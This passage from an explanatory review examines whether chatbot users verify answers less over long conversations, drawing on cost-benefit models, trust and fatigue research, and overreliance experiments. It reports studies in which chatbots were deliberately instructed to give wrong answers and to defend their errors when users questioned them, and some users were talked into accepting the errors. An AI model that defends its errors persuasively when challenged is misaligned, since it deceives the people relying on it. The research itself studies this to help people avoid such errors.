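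Comparing conversations of equal length doesn't always solve the problem, because it creates a false trend when disputes determine how long a conversation lasts. Suppose 100 identical users each dispute 20% of answers and stop as soon as they accept one. Eighty accept the first answer and leave. Of the 20 who dispute it, 16 accept the second. Across all conversations, the dispute rate is correctly measured as 20% at both turns. But in the 16 conversations that last exactly two turns, every user disputes the first answer and accepts the second, so the dispute rate falls from 100% to zero even though no user's tendency to dispute has changed.

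Biswas and Lin's stretched conversations avoid the dropout problem because every conversation contributes to the beginning, the middle and the end. But the way users end conversations can still distort the results. If satisfied users write a last friendly message, scrutiny will seem to fall near the end, and if they leave without one, it may seem to rise. Either effect could in principle cancel out a real change and produce a flat line.

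Logs can make a conversation look shorter than it was. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found that among people who used WildChat more than once, 10.7% of sessions began by correcting or rewording a request from the previous 30 minutes. The log records such an extended attempt as two short conversations, and the move to a new chat hides the user's dissatisfaction with the old one.

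### Does one dispute lead to another?

Scrutiny could also make further scrutiny more likely within a conversation. A user who catches one mistake might begin to question everything, much as the quiz takers in the earlier experiment with Claude became warier. In the pooled data, a reply was 25.5 percentage points more likely to contain scrutiny if the user's previous qualifying reply had contained it, which looks like a strong effect.

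Most of that gap comes from differences between conversations. Users dispute nearly everything in some chats and almost nothing in others, so a reply that follows a dispute probably comes from a conversation with many disputes. Among the 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying replies, the most sceptical tenth had scrutiny in at least 70.6% of replies. This group included 14.0% of chats that opened with a technical problem, compared with 5.2% of chats about writing.

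To get around this, Biswas and Lin checked whether scrutiny was more common right after earlier scrutiny than in the rest of the *same* conversation.

| Comparison | Change in the chance of scrutiny after earlier scrutiny |
|---|---|
| All replies pooled | +25.5 points |
| Each conversation with itself, any length | -2.9 points |
| The same, at least 5 qualifying replies | Near zero |
| The same, at least 8 qualifying replies | +2.7 points |
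| The same, at least 10 qualifying replies | +3.9 points |
| At least 5 qualifying replies, with a correction for short conversations | +7.6 points |

The negative figure is probably misleading. If a conversation has four replies and only one is a check, every reply after the check has to be an acceptance, so checking seems to discourage more checking. This distortion is largest in short conversations, so Biswas and Lin also looked at longer ones and tried a correction. The correction estimates the effect separately in each half of a conversation, but it is unstable because some halves have only two or three replies. The real effect is likely to be a few points, far below 25.

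Biswas and Lin made a second estimate by shuffling the labels within each conversation. If a conversation contains many challenges, some will end up side by side in any order. In the real order, users challenged 34.6% of the time right after a challenge and 10.1% of the time right after accepting, a gap of about 25 points. After shuffling, the gap was still 18 points, so the order of the replies accounts for about 6 points. For checking, the gap was about 14 points in the real order and about 11 after shuffling, so order accounts for about 3.

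The shuffling result is also evidence about whether scrutiny declines. If people typically questioned the chatbot at the start and then stopped, their disputes would cluster in the early turns, and shuffling would break up the clusters. But shuffling shortened the longest unbroken run of scrutiny only slightly, from an average of 2.05 replies to 1.88. Many of these conversations are only five or six replies long, so this is better evidence about the first few turns than about the thirtieth.

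Shaikh and colleagues saw a similar pattern in WildChat when they looked at *repairs* and *rewordings*, messages in which a user corrects a misunderstanding or asks again in other words. These made up about 12% of all messages, but 30% of the messages that came right after a repair or rewording. Shaikh and colleagues interpret this as trouble building up over a conversation. But their figures pool all the conversations, so a few conversations with many repairs and rewordings could produce much of the increase, as with Biswas and Lin's 25.5-point figure.

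### Questioning in conversations that go back and forth

*The AI Fluency Index* (2026), published by Claude's maker, Anthropic, suggests that people question Claude more when they work with it for longer. It covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges. A Claude model recorded which of 11 behaviours that Anthropic regards as signs of skilled use appeared in each conversation. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% of conversations and checked facts in 8.7%.

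In 85.7% of the conversations, the user *iterated*, meaning they built on earlier replies to improve the work instead of taking the first answer. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of the conversations with iteration, compared with 3.2% of those without it, and pointed out missing context in 22.8%, compared with 5.7%.

These percentages count conversations, and a longer conversation has more chances to contain any given behaviour. Anthropic doesn't report how long the two kinds of conversation were. If users questioned Claude at the same rate per message in both, having about six times as many messages in one kind would produce the whole gap between 3.2% and 17.9%. A difference that large may be unlikely, but a smaller one could still explain a good part of the gap.

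Anthropic's method counts conversations that contain at least one check, so it can hide large differences in how often users check. If each answer is treated as a separate chance to check, about 64% of the invented sceptical users' two-turn conversations would contain at least one check, as would about 65% of the trusting users' ten-turn conversations. The two groups would look equally careful, although the sceptical users check answers four times as often.

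Questioning the reasoning and iterating also overlap by definition. A user who writes that a step in Claude's argument doesn't follow and asks for a better version is doing both. Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation and push back on anything that seems wrong. That may be good advice, but the company describes its findings as correlations, which can't show that a longer exchange makes anyone more critical.

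In about 12% of conversations in the same data, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an *artifact*, such as an app, a document or a piece of code. Users iterated in 94.1% of these conversations, compared with 84.5% of the others. But they less often questioned Claude's reasoning (13.0% against 16.2%) or checked facts (5.5% against 9.2%).

Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no checking, or that facts may matter less when someone is designing a web page. It also suggests that people may test the result outside the chat, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. If so, some of the users who appear least careful in the transcripts were checking their results elsewhere.

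## Why would checking fall, or rise, as an exchange gets longer?

Running a piece of code takes seconds, while tracing a claim in a report back to its source can take half an hour. If people weigh the effort of checking against the harm a mistake would do, how much they check should change whenever the effort, the possible harm or their opinion of the chatbot changes during a conversation. Tiredness, distraction and a friendly tone could also affect it.

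### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worthwhile when the loss it prevents on average, p × d × L, is greater than the time and effort it takes, c. Here p is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, and L is the loss from a missed error.

Suppose a wrong answer would delay Ana, the invented traveller, by 10 minutes. A check takes her 1 minute and catches 80% of errors. If p is the chance that the answer is wrong, checking saves her time on average only when p × 0.8 × 10 is more than 1, so p has to be above 0.125, or one in eight.

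Suppose also that Ana starts out expecting one wrong answer in five, as if she had already seen five answers and one had been wrong. Each answer she accepts as correct adds one to the total, so after n of them she estimates the chance of error as 1/(5 + n).

| Answers taken as right | Believed chance of error | Minutes a check saves on average | Does a 1-minute check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5 = 0.200 | 1.60 | Yes |
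| 1 | 1/6 = 0.167 | 1.33 | Yes |
| 2 | 1/7 = 0.143 | 1.14 | Yes |
| 3 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 1.00 | No, it only breaks even |
| 10 | 1/15 = 0.067 | 0.53 | No |
| 3, then one caught error | 2/9 = 0.222 | 1.78 | Yes |

Ana checks three answers, finds nothing wrong and stops. She may well do this even if the chatbot is as unreliable as she feared. If it is wrong one time in five and her checks miss a fifth of its errors, a checked answer looks right 84% of the time. All three answers would look right in about 59% of conversations, and she would stop checking while it was still worthwhile.

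From then on she gets little new evidence, but her confidence can keep growing. Nothing contradicts the answers she doesn't check, so she may count them as right. After seven unchecked answers, she counts ten as right and puts the chance of error at one in fifteen, although she has looked up only three.

*PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) builds a weaker version of this habit into a computer simulation of people reading human and AI answers. An answer that a simulated user accepts without checking affects trust 0.3 times as much as a checked one, on the grounds that people still notice obvious failures. The 0.3 is an assumption, and all the users are simulated.

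An error can restart checking. If Ana catches one after her first three right answers, her tally is two wrong in nine, well above one in eight. She would then need seven more right answers before checking stopped being worthwhile again. But if she has already counted seven unchecked answers as right, they offset the error. Her tally rises only to two in sixteen, which is exactly one in eight, so she doesn't resume checking.

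The stopping point depends heavily on the other numbers.

| Change to the example | Checking pays if p is above | Checking stops after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 3 right answers |
| A check takes 30 seconds | 0.063 | 11 right answers |
| A wrong answer costs an hour | 0.021 | 43 right answers |
| A check takes 2 minutes | 0.25 | It never starts |
| A check reveals only 40% of errors | 0.25 | It never starts |

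This could be one reason most participants in *The Decision to Verify* opened a website either on all six questions or on none. Someone who starts far from the threshold between checking and not checking may not cross it within six questions.

People can also shorten a check without dropping it. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models a worker who decides how long to inspect an AI's draft. In one example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, but leads to ten hours of lost time if it gets through. By Lijo's formula, the worker should spend about 12 minutes checking if one draft in ten is wrong, less than a minute if one in a hundred is, and no time if fewer than 0.85% are. A worker who grew more confident in the AI would therefore shorten checks before dropping them, which is close to what He and colleagues saw in their planning study.

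The rule doesn't include the number of turns. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who spreads checking over several rounds with an AI. In the simplest case, the same total effort is equally likely to catch an error whether it goes into one round or ten. On this account, length changes checking only through something that tends to change with it, such as the user's beliefs or the effort of looking something up.

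### Do people weigh checking in this way?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the cost-benefit idea with 731 people. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes chose the wrong exit. In one of the five studies, 114 people earned one cent per correct maze for half the session and 50 cents for the other half, in random order. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when they could earn 50 cents.

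Making errors easier to see also helped. In one version, the screen highlighted where the AI's suggested path went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. In another of the studies, participants gave up part of their pay to get an explanation, and gave up more for one that was easier to follow.

These results support two parts of the rule, the loss from an error and the effort of checking. They also show that one person can become more or less careful within a session as the stakes change. But the studies measured whether people accepted wrong answers, and checking meant tracing a path on the same screen, which is a different kind of effort from leaving a conversation to search the web. The studies also didn't compare long exchanges with short ones.

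Users describe the same pattern in their own habits. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of everyday use in German-speaking countries, many of the 192 participants said they verified answers that mattered to them at work or personally, but typically accepted answers to everyday questions without checking.

*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of people who use language models regularly, describes a participant who asked a model to find research papers and kept getting invented ones. Sorting through them would have taken at least as long as finding real papers, so the participant stopped using language models for that task. The simple rule leaves out this option because it only compares checking an answer with accepting it. Huang and colleagues include it in their model, where a worker can do the job by hand, use the AI and check,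 or use the AI without checking. A small difference in how well someone can spot errors may be enough to change which option they choose.

Other participants in the same study assumed an answer was wrong until they had checked it, and one described taking the chatbot's information and then going "somewhere else to verify it". Long experience had apparently not made them check less, at least by their own account.

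### Trust learned from experience

Biswas and Lin distinguish three kinds of trust, following Hoff and Bashir's (2015) research on automation. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as how much is at stake. *Learned trust* comes from experience with the system. Lee and See (2004) had earlier distinguished trust from reliance.

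Ana's falling estimate of p is a simple arithmetical version of learned trust. If learned trust explains a decline in checking, users should check less after answers they take as right, and their checking should still be low the next morning. They should check more after errors they notice. The quiz takers who became less willing to follow a deceptive model seem to have learned in this way.

People can also come to trust a model through experiences that have little to do with its accuracy. Quick, sensible-sounding replies make a conversation go smoothly whether or not they are true. *Authorship Drift* found a small average rise in trust from turn to turn, but Park and colleagues didn't test whether the model's answers justified it.

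### Automation complacency

*Automation complacency* is a decline in how well people monitor a machine that is doing part of their work. The classic examples are operators such as pilots, who supervise an automatic system while they do other things. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

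A user may become complacent because she is busy, without having decided that the chatbot is reliable. On a quiet evening, Ana might look up a closing time the chatbot gave her, but she might not bother while comparing hotel prices in another window. Her checking would fall over a long exchange if her other work increased, and recover once she had less to do, even if her opinion of the chatbot stayed the same.

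The remedy would also be different. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes periodically returning control to the operator as an established way to prevent complacency. For a chatbot user, this might mean occasionally answering a question without help.

Findings about operators may not apply to chatbot users. An operator watches a continuous process for rare failures and can miss one by looking away. A chatbot user has to read each reply to use it, so they have a natural moment each turn to decide whether to check.

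### Fatigue

Fatigue can reduce checking even if the user's opinion of the chatbot and the amount of other work stay the same. It raises c in the rule because the same check feels like more effort to a tired person. At the start, Ana's check is worth 1.6 minutes to her. If tiredness makes a one-minute check feel like two, she will skip it even though she still expects one answer in five to be wrong.

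Zerhoudi's simulated users have a limited budget of effort. Each check uses some of it, and part of it is restored when a session ends. When the budget is too low, they accept answers they would have preferred to check. They checked 34.5% of answers with this limit and 70.2% without it. The gap follows from how Zerhoudi set up the simulation, so it isn't evidence that real users tire at that rate. Researchers could test the simulation's prediction that checking falls within a session and recovers after a rest.

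He and colleagues blamed fatigue for the decline they saw during long planning tasks. A shortage of time can have a similar effect even when people aren't tired. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers who are poor at spotting errors shift towards using the AI's output unchecked when they no longer have enough time or attention to do the job by hand.

### The cost of leaving the chat

*Information foraging* theory compares people looking for information with animals looking for food. An animal leaves a bush when it could find berries faster elsewhere, even counting the walk. A person reading answers in a chat faces a similar choice, since leaving to search the web takes time and may turn up nothing. Biswas and Lin use the theory this way, treating the search for evidence as something people weigh against time and effort.

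The theory suggests that users will stay while the chat keeps giving them useful answers and look elsewhere when it stops. A longer conversation can make it harder to switch to another source. By turn 9, the conversation includes Ana's dates, her hotel and her dislike of early trains, none of which a search engine has. But checking can also get easier, because once she has opened the rail timetable, she can return to the tab and check another train in a few seconds.

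Checks also take longer when unchecked steps build up. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) studied people supervising AI agents on tasks such as online shopping and image editing. Asking them to confirm the work at intermediate points cut the average time per confirmation by 38%, because they had to think about only the most recent steps.

The same study suggests that checking is more useful early than late. Intermediate confirmations saved the most time when the agent made its mistake near the beginning. They saved about 2% of the time when the mistake came in the middle and added 4.5% when it came late. An early mistake can spoil everything built on it, so L is larger at the start. If Ana has the wrong dates in turn 1, the hotel, the trains and the museum visit are all wrong, but a mistake in the packing list affects only the packing. In conversations like this, people could sensibly check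 less as the exchange goes on, even if they never grow more confident.

### Friendliness and fluent answers

Users may also check less because a chatbot is pleasant and agrees with them, and rapport could build over many turns. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that people feel at ease when an answer fits what they already believe and feel friction when it doesn't. On this view, a chatbot that adapts to users' framing makes them less likely to examine their own beliefs. This is an argument from psychology, and the paper doesn't test whether users check less as a result.

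*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that users' confidence depends mainly on the language, density and style of an answer. Participants in its experiment missed some errors even though they knew the experiment's purpose. Polished writing may therefore reduce checking even before users have any record of accuracy to judge by. But if every answer is equally fluent, fluency better explains why checking starts low than why it would fall.

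In *The Decision to Verify*, a warm chatbot didn't clearly reduce visits to websites. This is the best evidence on tone so far, and it doesn't fit the simple explanation that rapport makes users check less. But participants exchanged few messages with the chatbot, so we can infer little from the result about a friendly relationship that develops over thirty turns or several months.

### Epistemic vigilance

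Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They call this *epistemic vigilance* and describe it as the opposite of blind trust, though not of trust itself. They compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they also keep track of where others are going, usually without noticing, and pay more attention when somebody looks careless or aggressive.

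Other psychologists have argued that people accept what they hear by default and examine it only afterwards. In one experiment, Gilbert and colleagues gave people sentences about invented words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and told them whether each was true or false. People who were distracted while being told this tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. Later researchers used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not find automatic acceptance.

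This account predicts that chatbot users will check little while nothing seems wrong, and that checking will rise quickly after a visible error or contradiction. Blanchard and colleagues similarly note that people in cooperative conversations seldom assess whether a claim is true unless something prompts them to. If so, few users work out the value of checking at every turn. The cost-benefit rule could still roughly describe when they check, because they are more likely to notice a problem in something that matters to them.

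But the theory was developed for human speakers. Sperber and colleagues think the main danger from other people is dishonesty, since others are mistaken about as often as we are. A chatbot's ordinary errors lack the signs that make people suspicious of a speaker, such as an obvious motive to mislead. The user's vigilance may therefore stay low until something contradicts the chatbot's answer, such as a castle gate that is locked at 8 p.m.

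### Telling the explanations apart

Correct answers, elapsed time and friendly messages increase together in an ordinary conversation, so a decline in checking would fit most of these explanations. The explanations differ in what should happen when only one of the three changes.

| Explanation | Checking should fall when | Checking should rise when |
|---|---|---|
| Learned trust | The user has taken more answers as right | The user finds an error, though less so after many right answers |
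| Automation complacency | Other work competes for attention | The other work ends |
| Fatigue | Time and effort add up, however accurate the answers are | The user has rested |
| Cost of leaving the chat | An outside check takes longer | A source is already open or easy to reach |
| Rapport | The chatbot is friendlier but no more accurate | The tone becomes more neutral |
| Epistemic vigilance | Nothing seems wrong, or the answer matters little | An error or contradiction appears |

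A break would help separate fatigue from learned trust. If people check more after half an hour away from the screen, tiredness was probably part of the reason they had been checking less. If they keep accepting answers without checking, they have more likely come to trust the chatbot.

Learned trust and vigilance both predict more checking after an error, so telling them apart depends on when the error occurs. Suppose Ana has accepted 20 answers as right when she catches a mistake. By her tally, the chance of error is now two in 26, or about 8%, which is still too low to make checking worthwhile. If people in her position start checking again at once, they are reacting to the error more strongly than a running tally would justify.

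The existing studies leave most of these explanations open. In *The Decision to Verify*, the rate of website visits stayed flat over about 20 minutes, which is some evidence against strong fatigue over that period. It isn't evidence against learned trust, because the chatbot was wrong on half of the questions. Anyone who noticed would have trusted it less, so learned trust wouldn't predict a decline in checking in this study. To test learned trust properly, researchers would need to record outside checks while people used a chatbot that was right most of the time.

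### When checking less is reasonable

A decline in checking can be reasonable. Suppose a chatbot gets one answer in 50 wrong, and that error would waste 10 minutes of Ana's time. If she takes a minute to check each answer and has an 80% chance of catching the error, she spends 50 minutes to save an average of 8. Experiments in which the chatbot is wrong half the time make constant checking look far more worthwhile than it would be with an accurate chatbot.

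But she needs to know that the chatbot is this accurate. Lijo calculates how many drafts a worker would have to check, without finding an error, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the threshold at which checking is worthwhile. For a threshold of 0.85%, the worker would have to check 352 drafts. By the same formula, Ana would have to check 23 answers for her threshold of one in eight, assuming that her checks never miss an error, but she stopped after three.

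If Ana only wants to save time on average, she can act on her best guess without being 95% sure. But after three answers, that guess still depends mostly on the one-in-five figure she started with. Guessing too low also loses more time than guessing too high. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its real value loses 33.5 minutes per task, including the time lost to missed errors, provided the real rate is above about 8.5%. A worker who believes the rate is ten times its real value loses about 7 minutes.

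A stronger reply is that the next question may be harder than the last ones. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with an AI whose success rate falls steadily from 100% on the easiest tasks to 30% on the hardest. On a fairly easy task, it might be wrong 7% of the time, and Ana would be right not to check. On a task a little harder than average, the same AI would be wrong 42% of the time, and a one-minute check would save her more than three minutes. If she keeps one tally of right and wrong answers across all kinds of questions, she will be as confident in the AI's answer about a ferry connection on a public holiday as in its answers about museum hours.

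Zerhoudi's simulated users avoid some of this problem by keeping a separate tally for each subject, such as medicine or finance. Lijo likewise requires the 352 clean drafts to come from the same kind of task. Real users have to judge whether a new question is of the same kind, and can get this wrong. Lijo discusses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that the AI handled badly. The consultants who used the AI worked faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted it too much because it did well on similar-looking work, but Lijo points out that they may also have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment had so few consequences for them.

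## Does less checking let more errors through?

Less checking should let more errors through, because in experiments most people don't notice a chatbot's wrong answer unless they look it up. The size of the increase depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, whether its accuracy drops as the conversation goes on, and whether later answers build on earlier ones.

### How often people accept wrong answers

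In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. In the experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random.

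People with a chatbot opened it on about half of the puzzles, and then followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. They were also more confident in their answers than people working alone (77% against 65%), and those who happened to get more puzzles with wrong chatbot answers were not clearly less confident.

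The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have reached the same wrong answer without help. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% measures the harm better, but it includes puzzles where people never opened the chatbot, so the harm was probably larger when they did.

The participants worked in private cubicles at a university laboratory, and their only real way to check an answer was to solve the puzzle themselves. The experiment therefore mostly shows what happens to errors when nobody checks an external source.

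In a follow-up with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. These participants followed wrong advice about as often as those with no time limit (72.3% against 74.6%). In another follow-up, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without payment or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

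Payment and feedback came together, so either could have caused the improvement. If feedback caused it, checking external sources might have a similar effect, because it also shows people whether the chatbot was right. Someone who stops checking would then lose some of the practice that helps them notice errors on their own.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who admit they don't know an answer have a reason to look it up. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that people seldom admit this once an AI model offers them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost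 always got wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. When money didn't depend on accuracy, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. Some people must therefore have given up right answers for the AI's wrong ones, rather than only using it to fill gaps in their knowledge. In the experiment that measured confidence, people averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

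In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In one of these, a reminder of the payments appeared with every question. Among people who could consult the AI, those with money at stake asked for its advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for the others. Those with money at stake also declined to answer more often (8% against 2%) and were right more often (16% against 11%).

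They still answered far too many questions. Under these payments, answering pays only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. If the percentages are shares of all six questions, people with AI lost about 6 cents per question, while people without it lost about half a cent.

In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a summary does above search results. Without money at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the questions when they saw the AI's answer and 35% when they didn't.

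Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone consulted another source, so the experiments can't show that people who stop saying "I don't know" also stop checking. Under the cost-benefit rule from the previous section, higher confidence makes a check less worthwhile. But if we treat confidence of 75.9 out of 100 as the probability of being right, the chance of error is almost one in four, which would still justify one of Ana's one-minute checks. The researchers didn't test a chatbot that is usually right, and the effect might be smaller with one.

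### What people do when they miss errors

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded what 77 people did while working with a chatbot that gave them false information. Participants ranked 15 items by importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot, built on GPT-4, gave a false ranking and made 11 errors about the article and 20 about the trip, such as wrong admission prices. Participants could also use a search engine.

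For the article and trip tasks, the researchers measured overreliance by the share of planted errors that appeared in a person's final work. For the ranking task, they compared each person's score with and without the chatbot. They then used software to group short sequences of clicks, scrolls and keystrokes, and found five patterns linked to unusually high or low overreliance.

| Behaviour | Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
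|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Trip | 5–6 copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs | 1–3 a minute, sometimes followed by edits |
| Starting | Article and trip | No clear pattern | Read the task carefully first |
| Consulting the chatbot | Ranking | Went back to it for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
| Editing | Article | Moved quickly to large blocks and pasted long passages | Changed particular words and sentences |
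| Hesitating | Ranking | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No clear pattern |

Only nine people fit the hesitation pattern, but it shows how checking within the chat can fail. They suspected something was wrong and asked the chatbot about it. One described explaining their disagreement to the chatbot and being convinced by its reply. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors, so asking it was bound to fail. When challenged, an ordinary chatbot might admit the mistake, or it might abandon a right answer.

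None of the five patterns involves visiting an outside page, although any participant could have looked up a museum's prices. The patterns are also only correlated with overreliance. Participants had 15 minutes per task, so heavy copying could reflect hurry as much as misplaced confidence. Because each person got one overreliance score per task, the study can't show whether people missed more errors towards the end of a task.

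### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested which features of an answer help people spot a mistake. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. Some answers were wrong, some included an explanation, and some included clickable sources.

Explanations made people more likely to follow an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

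A contradiction can expose an error without an external check. Suppose Ana had read in the reply about the castle that it closes at 10 p.m. and that the guards lock the gate at 8. She would have known that something was wrong, though not which time to believe. Long conversations contain more statements that could contradict each other, but the user has to remember the earlier statement to notice the contradiction.

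Kim and colleagues varied whether sources were present, but people chose whether to open them, so checking the sources may not explain all of the benefit. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who opened more websites were no more accurate, although searches in that study returned the same errors the chatbot made.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when an answer included sources, an explanation or both. Sources could therefore lead people to check less within the chat while helping them avoid errors.

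### Do chatbots make more errors in long conversations?

If a chatbot became less accurate as a conversation went on, a user who gradually checked less would be doing so just as checks became more useful. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on the same tasks, with the instructions either given all in one message or revealed piece by piece by a simulated user. For example, the user might ask how long a boy needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and only later mention that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses some to melting.

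Every model did worse when the information arrived gradually, by an average of 39%. Putting the same pieces into one message as a list restored nearly all of the lost performance, so the wording wasn't the main problem. The models tended to guess the missing details early, offer a complete answer and then rely too heavily on it. They also became less predictable, as the gap between a model's good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. One successful conversation is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed.

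The drop didn't clearly grow with length. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the researchers split 31 tasks into between one and eight pieces. Both models did much worse with two pieces than with one, but splitting the tasks further made little difference. The researchers also argue that models do better when each turn is a separate task. Performance might therefore drop less on Ana's questions about trams and castle hours than on a travel plan whose requirements come out over ten messages.

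Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but Chen, Wu and Leskovec report in *Found in Conversation* (2026) that newer models, even frontier ones, also do worse when information arrives gradually. They also trained small models to reach 92–100% of the performance those models achieve when given everything in a single message, so the weakness isn't inevitable in conversation.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on real patients' questions and their follow-ups, scoring each turn. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next. GPT-4o and Gemini also dropped once and then levelled off, while a Llama model got worse at every turn. All 238 conversations had at least three questions, so the early fall can't be explained by shorter conversations dropping out of the sample. But only 40 reached a sixth question, which makes the late scores less reliable. Follow-up questions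 may also be harder than opening ones, whatever the length of the conversation.

Other evidence suggests that some models perform well in long conversations. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether AI assistants can use evidence from earlier in a conversation. GPT-5's performance barely changed as conversations got longer, and it handled 76 of 100 cases correctly at all three stages tested. Openly available models declined by very different amounts, and two of the Qwen models partly recovered after the conversation was compacted (shortened to save space).

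Errors can also accumulate in a piece of work even if the model doesn't become more error-prone. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields of work. They asked each model to make an edit and then undo it, for instance by splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and merging them again. A perfect model would restore the original every time. The table shows the average share of content that survived for three of the strongest models in early 2026.

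| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

Each edit was a new session, so the damage built up in the document without the model having to keep track of a long chat. New damage slowed over time. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 points over the first two edits and 0.6 over the last two, perhaps because many of the later edits repeated earlier ones. Someone who checked only the latest edit could find little wrong with it even though more than a quarter of the document was already damaged. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly.

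Chatbots often do worse after the first message, especially when the user adds requirements gradually. There is less evidence that they keep getting worse with every turn.

### Twenty turns with one expected error

A simple calculation shows how much the timing of checks could matter. Suppose a conversation has 20 turns and one expected error, and that checking a turn against an external source catches 80% of the errors in it. If the chance of error is constant, it is 5% per turn. If it rises evenly from 2% in the first turn to 8% in the last, it still averages 5%, so the expected total is also one.

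A user who checks 30% of answers throughout catches 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 errors on average and misses 0.76. If checking instead falls evenly from 50% to 10%, the average is still 30%, and the user again misses 0.76 if the error rate is constant. If the error rate rises during the conversation, the user misses about 0.80, because they check most when errors are least common.

| Share of answers checked | Missed errors, flat error rate | Missed errors, rising error rate |
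|---|---|---|
| 50% throughout | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 30% throughout | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Falls from 50% to 10% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Rises from 10% to 50% | 0.76 | 0.72 |

For the same number of checks, the falling pattern lets through at most 0.04 more errors per conversation than steady checking, or about one extra error in every 28 conversations. This is small given that the chance of error quadruples. The tests of conversations suggest that the chance of error jumps after the opening message more than it climbs steadily. With a 2% chance in the first turn and about 5.2% in each later turn, the falling pattern would miss about 0.77 errors per conversation.

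The number of checks matters more. A user who keeps checking 50% of the time misses 0.60 errors per conversation, while one who starts at 50% and drifts down to 10% misses between 0.76 and 0.80, which is one extra missed error every five or six conversations.

Users would also miss fewer errors if they were better at choosing which answers to check. The calculation assumes that people are as likely to check right answers as wrong ones, which is roughly how participants behaved in *The Decision to Verify*. If someone checked 60% of the wrong answers but still only 30% of all answers, they would miss 0.52 errors, fewer than someone who checked half of all answers at random. But if checking a wrong answer revealed the error only 40% of the time, a user who checked 30% of answers at random would miss 0.88 errors.

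### When later answers build on earlier ones

The calculation so far weights every missed error equally, but an early error can do more damage than a late one, as with Ana's wrong travel dates.

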